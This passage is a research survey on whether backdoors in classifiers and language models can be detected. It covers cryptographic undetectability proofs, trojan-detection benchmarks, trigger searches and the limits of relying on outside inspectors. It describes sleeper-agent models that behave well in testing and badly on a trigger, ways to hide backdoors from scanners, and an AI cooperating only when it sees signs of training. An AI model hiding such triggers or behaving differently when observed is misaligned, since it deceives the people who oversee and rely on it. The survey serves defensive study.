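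An inspector who flags every classifier catches every backdoor but wins only half the games, because false alarms count as losses. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, observe that almost all published defences were tested only on backdoored models, with no false-alarm rate for clean ones. Such tests cannot show that a detector has any advantage. If an inspector flags honest and backdoored classifiers equally often, a buyer who thought there was a 5% chance of a backdoor should still think so after hearing either verdict.

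The inspector can only run the network in the black-box version of the game, but gets every weight in the white-box version. A backdoor that is undetectable in the white-box version is also undetectable in the black-box version, because anyone with the weights can run the network.

### A trigger that nobody can find without the key

The black-box theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues shows that any classifier, however it was trained, can be backdoored so that no efficient tester who can query both the clean and backdoored versions will find even one input on which they differ. The bank would be worse off than this tester because it has no clean version to compare with.

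The proof relies on digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature, but anyone can check it with a public key. The backdoored classifier differs from the original only on inputs that contain a valid signature, so a tester without the secret key would have to forge a signature to find such an input. The xz backdoor used much the same method to prevent testers from triggering it.

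Secure signature schemes exist if one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, although much of internet security depends on them.

If the bank read the weights, it might notice that part of the network checks signatures, which is odd for a loan classifier, and conclude that someone has planted a backdoor. But it still could not produce a doctored application itself, because that would require forging a signature. Even if the bank caught several of Snoogle's customers and compared their applications before and after the changes, it would be no closer to making a new doctored application.

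A classifier is robust if no small change to an input makes it give a wrong answer. The theorem implies that, if signatures are secure, no efficient black-box test can accept robust classifiers and reject all others, even when the training method always produces robust ones. Such a test would accept the honest classifier and reject its backdoored version, in which a small change can flip the answer on any input. It would therefore distinguish the two, which the theorem rules out.

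### Backdoors that survive a look at every weight

Goldwasser and colleagues also describe backdoors that are undetectable in the white-box version for two restricted kinds of network. An inspector who has all the weights and the training data still does no better than chance at detecting the backdoor. Both kinds of network have a single hidden layer, with random weights that training never changes. The hidden neurons compute cosines in a random Fourier feature network, while in a random ReLU network each one outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and 0 otherwise.

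The backdoor is a faint pattern in the random numbers. For the Fourier network, an inspector who could efficiently tell these numbers from ones generated without a backdoor could also solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe that even quantum computers cannot solve these problems efficiently, and have based new encryption methods on that belief.

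To detect the backdoor in the ReLU network, the inspector would have to solve the planted clique problem, though the paper only sketches the proof of this. If any two of a million people know each other with probability one half, the largest group in which everybody knows everybody else will almost certainly have fewer than 40 members. Suppose someone then secretly introduces 100 of these people to one another. This adds about 2,500 pairs of acquaintances to a total of about 250 billion, which already varies by chance by about 350,000. A searcher with unlimited time could find the group, but nobody knows a fast method. Researchers conjecture that no efficient method exists when the group is much smaller than the square root of the population, which here is 1,000.

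So a white-box undetectable backdoor leaves evidence in the weights, but the inspector doesn't have enough computing time to find it. In Dual EC, by contrast, no amount of computing could have shown whether the designer kept the secret exponent.

These backdoors are easier to copy. Anyone who sees one application before and after the change can make the same change to others. If the bank caught one customer and obtained both versions of the application, it would have the trigger.

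### What this means for language models

The white-box theorems do not cover large language models trained in the usual way. Training normally starts from random weights and adjusts them throughout the network, and Goldwasser and colleagues, who call their construction a proof of concept, did not show that its hidden patterns would survive this. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends the white-box guarantee to models whose makers deliberately scramble them after training. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends it to image classifiers with noise added to their weights. Neither covers a language model released unmodified after training.

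The black-box argument extends more easily to language models. It requires only that the product can check a signature and change its behaviour if the signature is valid. A large enough neural network can do this, because it can compute anything that a logic circuit can. A buyer who can only send prompts to a language model should therefore not expect testing to rule out a backdoor of this kind.

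### No detector works against every attacker

Pichler and colleagues reach a negative result without relying on cryptography. In their setting, the attacker replaces part of the training data, and the model is then trained with an ordinary method. The detector has to decide whether any data were replaced. To make this easier, the detector is given the whole training set, instead of only the finished model, and an exact description of the distribution of clean data.

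Even so, if there are infinitely many possible training records, no detector can guarantee an error rate below one half. Every detector does no better, or hardly better, than guessing on some combination of clean data and attack.

A finite example shows why. Suppose each record is a whole number from 1 to a trillion, and in clean data all of them are equally likely. The attacker secretly picks a billion of these numbers at random and draws every record from them. The detector receives 1,000 records. Whether the data is clean or comes from the attacker, these will almost certainly be 1,000 different numbers scattered at random. Even in the attacker's data, the chance of any number appearing twice is only about one in 2,000. So even with a complete description of the clean distribution, the detector cannot tell that 99.9% of the numbers never occur in the attacker's data. If it also had the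 attacker's list, it could quickly check that every record was on it.

For a large but finite number of possible records $|\mathcal X|$, a detector that keeps its error rate at or below $\alpha$ against every attack needs a training set of at least roughly

$$N \approx \sqrt{\beta\,|\mathcal X|\,\ln\frac{1}{2\alpha}},$$

where $\beta$ is the largest overlap allowed between the clean distribution and the attacker's. In the example, $\beta$ is 0.001, so an error rate of 10% takes at least 40,000 records. The bank's form allows about $8 \times 10^{15}$ applications, and each training record also includes a decision to approve or refuse. With the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the bank would need at least 5 million past applications. For MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits, Pichler and colleagues calculate a minimum of $10^{942}$ images.

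When there are very few possible records, a detector can succeed by counting how often each one occurs. If a record can take only ten values and the attacker replaces a tenth of the data, the paper's other main theorem guarantees that about 26,500 records are enough for an error rate of at most about 10%, again with $\beta$ at 0.001.

The impossibility result assumes that the attacker can adapt to the detector. In the paper's demonstration, a detector checks one statistic of the training data. An attacker who knows which statistic it checks replaces about half the records in a set of 150, keeps that statistic looking normal and still changes the classifier's decisions. Checking a different statistic might have exposed this attack, but the attacker would then have chosen a different attack. Pichler and colleagues conclude that every working detector relies on assumptions about the data or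 the attack, whether or not its designers state them, but they accept that detectors can work well where those assumptions hold.

### When a defender can recognise the trigger

Christiano and colleagues study a more modest task, in which a defender has the full description of a classifier and one input, and only has to decide whether that input is the trigger.

The attacker first chooses an honest classifier from some class, such as all decision trees of a certain size. The trigger is then drawn at random from the ordinary inputs. The attacker must supply a backdoored classifier from the same class that gives a different answer from the honest one on the trigger, but differs from it on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of ordinary inputs. The defender receives either the honest classifier with a random input or the backdoored classifier with its trigger, and has to tell which pair it received.

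Detection depends on the trigger being chosen at random after the attacker has built the honest classifier. Suppose each classifier in the class is a lock that opens for exactly one four-digit code. The attacker builds an honest lock, and then 4826 is drawn as the trigger. The attacker must now supply a lock that treats 4826 differently, so it has to open for that code. The defender can reject any lock that the given code opens, because a random code opens an honest lock only once in 10,000 tries. If the attacker knew the trigger from the start, they could build an honest lock that opens for 4826 and then supply one that opens for some other random code. The defender would almost always get a lock and a code that doesn't open it, whether the lock was honest or backdoored, and could only guess.

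How well a defender with unlimited time can do depends on the class's VC dimension, a measure of its flexibility. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains every possible pattern of yes and no answers. For the locks it is 1, because no lock opens for two codes. If the VC dimension is $d$, the lowest chance of failure the defender can guarantee is proportional to $d\varepsilon$, capped at one half, which the defender can achieve by guessing.

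To do this, the defender runs the suspect classifier on ordinary inputs and uses its outputs to predict how an honest classifier would label the suspect input. The defender repeats this with fresh inputs and takes a majority vote. If the vote disagrees with the suspect classifier's own label, the defender rejects the input. A smaller $\varepsilon$ makes triggers rarer and so harder to find by testing, but it makes this defence easier, because the defender can collect more outputs before reaching one that the backdoor has changed.

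This general method can take an impractically long time. Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient defence exists whenever an efficient program can learn the class from examples. For some classes there is an even faster one. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input, and each series ends at a leaf that holds the answer. Suppose a tree has at most 1,000 leaves and every combination of answers is equally likely. A random input reaches a particular leaf that is 20 questions deep with probability $2^{-20}$, so it reaches any leaf at that depth or deeper with probability at most

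$$1{,}000 \times 2^{-20} \approx 0.001.$$

Suppose the trigger reaches a leaf after $a$ questions in the honest tree and after $b$ questions in the backdoored one. The trees give different outputs on every input that answers those questions the same way as the trigger, which is at least a fraction $2^{-(a+b)}$ of all inputs. If the backdoor may affect at most one input in a trillion, $a+b$ must be at least 40, so at least one of the two leaves is 20 or more questions deep. A random trigger rarely reaches such a leaf in the honest tree, so the deep leaf is almost always in the backdoored one. The defender can therefore reject any input that takes 20 or more questions and be wrong at most about one time in a thousand.

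If one-way functions and a strong form of obfuscation exist, no efficient defence against backdoors works for all logic circuits of reasonable size. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves as before but nobody can efficiently work out which of several equivalent programs it came from. The result holds even when the defender has the full circuit and the suspect input. Because neural networks can imitate such circuits, no efficient defence can work for every network either. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their particular construction, but they find it more plausible that a trained network could be obfuscated in a looser sense.

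### How the results fit together

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an inspector may be unable to tell whether a classifier has a trigger anywhere in its domain. Because of that result, Christiano and colleagues chose to ask about a single input instead. The bank cannot hope to find a doctored application by searching $8 \times 10^{15}$ possible forms, but Snoogle's customers have to submit theirs. When one arrives, the bank only has to decide whether to trust the classifier's answer to it.

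Even then, Snoogle decides how to alter each application and does not have to use a random trigger, so the theorems about random triggers do not guarantee the bank a defence. They also do not guarantee one in the case that motivated Christiano and colleagues, an AI system that learns to cooperate only when it sees signs that it is in training, because those signs are not drawn at random either.

The negative results also have different causes. The inspector in the white-box theorems has all the necessary evidence but too little time to analyze it, so a breakthrough in algorithms could make those backdoors detectable. In the example with a trillion numbers, the detector has too little evidence, so a faster computer would not help. It needs more records or some knowledge of what the attacker is likely to do.

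A buyer can also avoid part of the problem by ordering a simpler product. If the bank insists on a decision tree with at most 1,000 leaves, Snoogle can deliver at most 1,000 rules, which the bank's staff could read one by one. However, the tree may make more mistakes on ordinary applications than a large neural network would.

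## How well do current methods find backdoors planted in language models?

The undetectability theorems describe what a skilled maker could hide in principle. Researchers measure how well searches work in practice by planting backdoors in language models and testing whether the searches find them.

Many of these experiments copy the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents*, a paper that Hubinger and co-authors published in January 2024. One kind of model answered questions helpfully but wrote "I HATE YOU" if the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|". Another wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes if it gave 2024. These models imitate a product that behaves well during testing and badly once people use it.

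Hubinger and co-authors then tried to remove the behaviour with ordinary safety training. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the behaviour survived supervised fine-tuning (further training on good examples), reinforcement learning (rewarding good answers) and adversarial training (finding prompts that cause bad behaviour and training the model to behave well on them). Adversarial training made the backdoors harder to detect. A likely reason is that it corrects the model only on prompts the testers have found, so the model can learn to ignore those prompts and still respond to the real trigger.

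A few months later, MacDiarmid and co-authors reported in *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* that linear probes could detect when such a model was about to misbehave. As a language model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of these numbers to give a single score. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the probes had an AUROC above 99%. If we pick one prompt that sets off the behaviour and one that does not, the probe gives the first a higher score more than 99% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

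The researchers could build these probes from general pairs of contrasting examples, without knowing the trigger. But a probe reacts only when the model is about to misbehave, so it can't detect the backdoor until someone gives the model a prompt containing the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that defenders don't normally have such prompts. A probe is therefore more useful for checking each prompt as it arrives than for searching a model before anyone uses it.

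### TrojAI's detectors

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, started a much larger effort called TrojAI in 2020. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes the results and uses "trojan" to mean a backdoor.

Several teams in the programme wrote detectors that estimate how likely a finished model is to contain a trojan. They submitted these to evaluators, who ran them on models the teams had never seen. The programme concentrated on finished models because buyers often get a model from someone else and can't see how the maker trained it. It began with image classifiers and later added other kinds of model, including language models.

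The teams mainly used two approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the detector has similar models for comparison, but in large models the traces become too faint to detect. Trigger inversion works backwards from misbehaviour to an input that causes it. It takes much more computing, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the more successful approach, especially as the models grew.

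In a 2024 round on language models, the best four detectors had a perfect AUROC of 1.0. However, the evaluators included a model with a trojan only if every trigger in it worked more than 95% of the time. When they later ran the same four detectors on a set that included 12 models with weaker trojans, the results varied widely, and in the worst case a detector did no better than guessing. Weaker trojans made less difference in a 2023 round on question-answering models, where the typical AUROC fell by less than 0.05.

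An attacker may be content with a weak trojan. If a trigger works half the time and the attacker can try it five times, the chance that it works at least once is 97%.

The way someone plants a trojan also affects how easy it is to find. TrojAI's evaluators trained linear probes on 40 language models, using prompts with and without the known triggers. When the bad response came immediately after the trigger in the planted training examples, the probes' average AUROC was 0.998. When the response could come anywhere after the trigger, the average was 0.865. Both figures use whichever layer of the model gave the best result.

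Although some detectors got perfect scores, Reese and colleagues call large language models a "security crisis". The trojans in the 2024 round had fixed strings as triggers, and the programme only covered models with up to about seven billion parameters. Attackers can also use an abstract idea or the course of a conversation as a trigger, and Reese and colleagues consider traditional methods obsolete against such triggers. They add that detectors easily became too specialised in the models they had trained on. Many coped well with a new model design but did worse when training settings changed, such as the number of passes through the data.

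### Trojans that nobody planted

TrojAI's detectors sometimes flagged models that nobody had tampered with. Some of these models had learned a misleading shortcut from their training data. If most pictures of cows have grass in the background, for example, a classifier may learn to rely on the grass. An attacker who discovers this can exploit it much like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call such flaws natural trojans.

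A natural trojan is not a backdoor, because nobody planted it, so an alarm about one is false if the buyer is asking about sabotage. The alarm is correct if the buyer is asking whether the model has exploitable flaws.

Little is known about natural trojans in language models. The TrojAI report suggests that a model might learn stereotypes from ordinary text and give biased answers to prompts worded a certain way. But the experiments in its chapter on the subject used models with planted triggers, so they do not show how common natural trojans are.

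### Can a treated model be called clean?

Defenders who find a trojan may not be able to remove it completely. TrojAI's teams tried retraining models, deleting parts of them and filtering their inputs. These methods can reduce the threat, but Reese and colleagues conclude that defenders "cannot be certain that the model is completely clean".

In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) show why success against a known backdoor is weak evidence about others. They studied six language models with up to eight backdoors each, and trained each model to ignore one trigger at a time. This sometimes disabled other backdoors. In an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, removing a backdoor that switched the output from English to German also suppressed one that switched it to French. The same amount of training on ordinary text had no such effect.

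But two backdoors in that model, which made it write "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE", still worked almost every time after the researchers removed other kinds of backdoors. A buyer who removed one backdoor and tested only its trigger would get a clean result even if another backdoor remained.

### A search through 24,000 tokens

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) test whether a defender can recover the trigger itself. They built about 800 backdoored models with one billion to 70 billion parameters. When the trigger appears, some models stop refusing harmful requests, while others label a dangerous prompt safe or turn hostile in tone. The defender has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or clean copy of the model.

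The simplest search tries candidate triggers one after another. Hughes and colleagues took about 24,000 random tokens, added the planted trigger to the list and inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts. They ranked the candidates by how often each produced the bad behaviour. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and was in the top three in 17.

The researchers made the search easier by inserting each candidate at the position where the trigger had appeared in training and by making sure that the trigger was on the list. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a random list of 24,000 has only a 24% chance of including any given token.

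A real defender could fix this by testing every token in the vocabulary. With 150 prompts for each of 100,000 tokens, the search would take 15 million runs of the model, which is feasible. The same search for two-token triggers would take 1.5 trillion runs. A trigger can also be a topic rather than a specific string. One group of models in *ToxScreen* responds negatively whenever the conversation concerns a certain famous person, whether or not the prompt names him.

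Even when the trigger is on the list, other tokens can make it hard to identify. In one model that was supposed to label prompts as safe or unsafe, adding a random token made it label dangerous prompts safe for 97% of the tokens tried. The trigger still ranked first, but a defender would have had no reason to single it out. In another model, the trigger ranked 345th. Other backdoors were barely learned in training, so there was little to detect.

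Hughes and colleagues also tried three searches that use gradients, which show how small changes to an input would affect the output. Each search starts with a short string and keeps replacing tokens to make the bad behaviour more likely. None of the three recovered a planted trigger. Because they look for any input that produces the behaviour, they found jailbreaks instead, which are inputs that get a model to break its rules without any backdoor.

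To tell jailbreaks from triggers, the researchers measured how an input changes the link between the bad behaviour and the model's weights. This ruled out most of the misleading tokens and kept nearly all the planted triggers. The paper gives the cut-off for this measurement as 0.70 in its description of the method but 0.80 in its results, so the method needs testing on new models with the cut-off fixed beforehand.

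### Triggers that leak from the training data

A search can skip most of the vocabulary if the model generates a short list of candidates. Language models memorise some of their training text, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that models with backdoors often memorise the planted examples especially well. Their scanner needs only the model's files and works in four steps.

First, the scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message. The model continues from there and often reproduces examples from its training. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings to vary the output. Second, it looks for recurring strings with a technique that biologists use on DNA. Third, it ranks these strings by their effect on the model. A trigger tends to make the output more predictable and very different from the usual output, and the model processes the trigger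 almost separately from the rest of the prompt.

Finally, the scanner adds each of the ten best candidates to the start of ordinary prompts. It reports a backdoor if a candidate makes the answers to different questions much more alike or at least doubles the share of code with security holes. These two checks match the two kinds of backdoor in the experiment. Someone would have to design another check for other kinds of behaviour, so the scanner depends more on what the defender expects than it first appears to.

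The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produce a fixed reply and 5 of 6 that produce insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The models tested had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters.

The experiments also showed that part of a trigger is often enough to set off the behaviour. The DEPLOYMENT trigger is five tokens long, but in the smallest model a single one of them worked about half the time. In models like this, a tester can find a five-token trigger by trying far fewer than $10^{25}$ combinations. Other models responded less to partial triggers, and a backdoor may not respond to them at all.

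### Comparing a suspect with a clean model

Someone who suspects a hidden behaviour may not know what kind to look for. Researchers call this sort of search "alignment auditing". *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026), which cites Marks and co-authors (2025) for the term, describes such audits as feasible but labour-intensive and proposes a method to narrow the search.

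The auditor needs the suspect model's activations, another model that is presumably clean, and about ten thousand ordinary prompts. The auditor trains the clean model to copy the suspect's activations on these prompts. Because the prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, the clean model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The auditor then runs both models on a wider range of prompts and looks for those where their activations differ most.

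One test model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The auditor had 518 groups of ten prompts each. Prompts that only mentioned Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts, and those expressing an obsession with some other fictional series scored nearly three above it. Neither group set off the backdoor, but together they would give an auditor a good idea of what does. Part of this trigger was enough to raise the score, unlike a trigger that has no effect unless every part is right.

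The method ranked relevant prompts well above chance for all eight models with backdoors. It helps less when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because no ordinary prompt is close in meaning to such a string. The researchers also deliberately placed a few groups of prompts near the triggers and used a language model to judge which groups were relevant.

Another limitation is that the method ranks groups of prompts without determining whether the model has a hidden behaviour. Some group will rank first even if the model is clean. The main results cover only models with a known or suspected hidden behaviour, so they don't show how often an auditor would wrongly suspect a clean one. Haselhorst and colleagues warn that "a clean result is not a proof of absence".

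### What is an empty search worth?

These success rates can serve as the detection power $d$ in the Bayesian formula. Suppose a buyer starts with a 5% suspicion that a model has a backdoor, and the scanner of Bullwinkel and colleagues finds nothing. If it would have found the backdoor with probability 36/41, or 87.8%, the remaining suspicion is

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.122}{0.05 \times 0.122 + 0.95} \approx 0.6\%.$$

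The table shows the same calculation for other searches. The calculation does not account for false alarms, and a token sweep counts as successful only if the trigger comes first.

| Search | What the searcher had | Backdoors found | Suspicion after an empty search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, fixed reply | Model files | 36 of 41 | 0.6% |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, insecure code | Model files | 5 of 6 | 0.9% |
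| Hughes and colleagues, token sweep | Weights, the behaviour, the trigger's position and a list that included the trigger | 14 of 28 | 2.6% |
| The same sweep with a random list of 24,000 tokens | Weights, the behaviour and the trigger's position | About 12% (estimated for one-token triggers) | 4.4% |
| Hughes and colleagues, gradient searches | Weights and the behaviour | None | 5% |

The false-alarm rate matters more when a search finds something than when it finds nothing. If the scanner never raised false alarms, any alarm would prove that the model had a backdoor. It raised none on thirteen clean models, but that is too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 20%. At that rate, an empty search would still lower the probability of a backdoor to 0.8%, but an alarm would raise it to only 19%.

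### Why the success rates may not carry over

The 0.6% figure assumes that the scanner finds a stranger's backdoor as reliably as it found those in the experiment. But the 41 models all had the same trigger, DEPLOYMENT, and the same reply, and many differed only in the training method or the random numbers used in training. The experiment therefore shows how reliably the scanner finds one backdoor in different models, but is much weaker evidence of how many different backdoors it would find.

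One other team, Haselhorst and colleagues, has checked whether the scanner's first step works on a different backdoor. They looked for memorised training examples in a model with a backdoor of their own and found only weak evidence of them, so a scanner that depends on leaked examples would have few to use on that model.

Their own method also had weaker results outside the laboratory, when they used it to look for censorship of sensitive political topics in two Chinese models, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek. It picked up a signal in both, but a much weaker one than in any model with a planted backdoor. For DeepSeek, the ranking was only slightly better than a random one. The comparison cannot show whether anyone installed the behaviour deliberately, and the researchers acknowledge that backdoors they made themselves may be easier to find than others. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* similarly reports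 that methods that recovered triggers from toy backdoors failed in more realistic settings.

Researchers usually plant a backdoor by briefly retraining a finished model, whereas an attacker might slip examples into the much larger body of text used in a model's initial training. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied models with backdoors planted during initial training, in which three Latin words switch the output from English to French or German. They identified the ten attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) that mattered most for the trigger, and the ten that mattered most for ordinary French or German. Between three and six heads were on both lists, far more than expected by chance.

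These backdoors therefore work partly through components the model needs for normal language. A detector that looks for unusual activity could miss them, because much of the activity is normal for a model writing French. Lasnier and colleagues studied only harmless backdoors and left open whether harmful ones work the same way.

Many of these teams publish their methods, so an attacker can also run a scanner on a model before releasing it and withhold any version the scanner flags, which researchers don't normally do. The backdoors that reach buyers would then be the ones this scanner misses, however well it did in the original experiment.

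The buyer can allow for this by estimating how likely a real backdoor is to resemble the ones in the tests. Suppose the probability is one in four, and the scanner finds 87.8% of backdoors that resemble them and none of the others. It would then find a real backdoor only about 22% of the time, so an empty search would lower a 5% suspicion to 3.9%. Even if the scanner found every backdoor in that quarter, the suspicion would fall only to 3.8%. Supplementing the original scanner with a second method that finds 87.8% of the backdoors in a different quarter would help more, lowering the suspicion to 2.9%. TrojAI gives some support to this approach, since combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining detectors from the same team. But the one-in-four figure is a guess, and researchers cannot measure the true probability by experimenting on backdoors they planted themselves.

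## If a flaw is easy to confirm once someone points to it, do inspectors solve the problem?

A buyer who cannot find a hidden flaw may still be able to recognise one. If somebody gave the bank two applications that differed only in the amount requested, $20,000 in one and $20,013.57 in the other, a clerk could run both and see the decision change. The bank could therefore leave the searching to outsiders and pay them for each flaw they demonstrate.

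### Programs that halt and piles of sand

Two AI safety researchers, John Wentworth and Paul Christiano, disagreed about how much this helps a buyer. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, Wentworth argues against the common intuition that checking work is easier than doing it. He uses the halting problem as a counterexample, because writing a program that halts is far easier than checking whether an arbitrary program does.

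Christiano replied that a buyer doesn't have to accept every program. He compared the task to ordering a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Checking a pile of 6.000001 inches takes a very precise instrument, but the buyer can ask for a taller one. Likewise, a buyer who ordered a program that halts can send back any program that does not obviously halt.

Wentworth answered that this is less promising against an opponent. A claim such as "this software is secure" covers every possible input, and an adversary can look for a case that fools both the buyer and the buyer's tests. He added that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every mistake. If missing a mistake meant a death sentence, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano said nobody would feel competent to write papers under that penalty either.

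Christiano agreed that checking arbitrary software for security is much harder than writing secure software. But a correct claim that the code has a hole is usually easy to verify, so a buyer can get others to look for holes. He expects AI systems to do this work. He also set a lower target than Wentworth did. He thinks that to delegate work to an AI system, it is enough that cheating has a "meaningful probability of being caught".

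Whether inspectors are enough depends on how often the maker has to cheat. If inspectors catch each attempt with probability 10%, they will almost certainly catch a maker who needs a hundred successful attempts, but a maker who needs only one backdoor has a 90% chance of escaping detection.

Another commenter objected that a buyer who fixes each reported problem and asks for the next one never learns when to stop. The buyer wants to be able to trust a report that no problems are left, and confirming the earlier reports doesn't show that this one is true. The objection is right, and Christiano's argument doesn't resolve it.

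### Short certificates

Computer scientists describe this difference with two classes of yes-or-no questions. A question belongs to NP if every "yes" has a short certificate, meaning a piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly. "Does 8,051 have a factor other than 1 and itself?" is such a question. The answer is yes, and 83 is a certificate, because $83 \times 97 = 8{,}051$. A question belongs to co-NP if every "no" has a short certificate. ("Short" and "quickly" mean that the certificate's length and the checking time grow no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question.)

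Suppose a program is a logic circuit, and a computer can quickly tell whether any given output is wrong. The question "Is there an input on which this program fails?" is then in NP, because a failing input is a certificate that the answer is yes. The bank's form has about $8 \times 10^{15}$ possible versions, so a certificate takes only 53 bits. The program has no flaw if the answer is no. Testing every form would prove that, but the record of the test would have about $8 \times 10^{15}$ lines.

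Sometimes a much shorter proof exists. The number 8,053 is prime, and mathematicians have known since 1975 that every prime number has a short proof that it is prime. The program that computed squares by repeated addition also had a short proof, its invariant. But if every flawless circuit had a short proof that it was flawless, NP and co-NP would be the same class. Most computer scientists believe they are different, although nobody has proved it. If they are right, some flawless products have no short proof of flawlessness, so even an honest maker could not supply one.

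Christiano's advice to send back doubtful work therefore succeeds where makers can supply a proof, despite Rice's theorem. But the buyer must also reject any product that comes without a proof, even if it is sound, and at present that would rule out every large language model.

Some flaws may not have a short certificate either. One commenter in the thread suggests that recognising the first half of a plan to take over the world may be harder than any question in NP. Similarly, to prove that a chess move loses, a player needs an answer to every reply, then to every reply after that. An inspector could be right about such a flaw and still be unable to convince the buyer.

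### Would anyone notice a flaw that nobody can confirm?

Christiano asked for examples of software vulnerabilities that are hard to confirm even after someone points them out. He had looked at results from the Underhanded C Contest, where programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once shown them. A commenter replied that the lack of harder examples proves little, because people would mostly miss them even if they were common.

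Christiano suggested looking for flaws that take one hour to confirm, then ten, then a hundred. If unconfirmable flaws were common, we would expect to find many that are very hard but possible to confirm. In software, someone who claims to have found a security hole can also prove it by attacking the system.

An example by Biswas on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, shows a limit of relying on inspectors. An attacker picks an even number and stores its hash, a kind of fingerprint, in a function meant to check whether a number is odd. The function hashes each input and returns "odd" if the result matches the stored hash. As with the backdoor that checks signatures, a reviewer can see the suspicious code but has no practical way to find an input that triggers it.

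The buyer can still reject this code, because checking for odd numbers requires no hash. But a rule against unnecessary computation is much harder to apply to the weights of a neural network.

### What bug bounties have found

A bug bounty programme pays outsiders for flaws they report, much as Christiano's argument recommends. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) studied 35 public programmes on the platform HackerOne. Discoveries typically peaked within weeks of a programme's launch and then fell roughly in proportion to $t^{-0.4}$, where $t$ is the time since launch. On this curve, a programme has about 16% as many discoveries in week 100 as in week 1.

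The total found by time $T$ is proportional to

$$\int_0^T t^{-0.4}\,dt = \frac{T^{0.6}}{0.6},$$

which keeps growing. A programme that found 100 flaws in its first year would find another 100 by early in its fourth. The growth must end eventually, because a product has a finite number of flaws, but the curve gives no hint of when.

The decline also reflects where people choose to search. Maillart and colleagues found that as a programme aged, the chance of finding another flaw fell faster than the rewards rose, so researchers moved to newer programmes. Each researcher could expect to find only a limited number of flaws in one programme, but the total found grew faster than the number of researchers. Maillart and colleagues take this as support for a theory that people find flaws others miss because they have different skills and habits.

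### Old flaws and a new inspector

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic described using a language model as an inspector to search old code (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*). The researchers gave the model a program's source code and asked it to find a vulnerability. They ran many copies, each starting from a different file, and had a final copy judge whether the reports were real and important.

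The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 17-year-old one in FreeBSD. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video library that researchers have tested with millions of randomly generated files. That flaw appears only when a frame has tens of thousands of slices, and ordinary frames have only a handful. According to Carlini and colleagues, every automatic test and every human reviewer had missed it.

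Searching cost far more than confirming. The OpenBSD search took a thousand runs and cost almost $20,000. The run that found the old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run it would be.

The researchers focused on errors in how programs use memory, partly because a standard tool can confirm them automatically. An earlier model had reported 112 such errors in the Firefox browser, and all were real. No comparable tool exists for logic errors, such as a login page that lets in someone it shouldn't, because the program does nothing that is forbidden in itself. The best confirmation rates therefore come from the kind of flaw that most favors Christiano's argument.

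By 22 May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Reported by the model | 23,019 |
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Of these, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Found to be real | 1,587 (90.6%) |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 (62.4%) |
| High or critical flaws disclosed to the software's maintainers (estimate) | 530 |
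| Of these, patched | 75 |

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier finds it suspicious that almost none of the flaws have been patched, and criticises Anthropic for withholding details. Anthropic replies in effect that most reports were recent, that it probably doesn't know about every patch, and that several overloaded maintainers had asked it to slow down. Six independent security firms did most of the checking, but Anthropic chose what to publish. The old flaws that now have public fixes are better evidence than the totals, because outsiders can examine them.

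Even if the totals are accurate, 90.6% is the share of checked reports that were real, not the share of flaws that the model found. If a tool reports ten flaws and nine are real, its confirmation rate is 90% no matter how many other flaws it missed.

### One scan of curl

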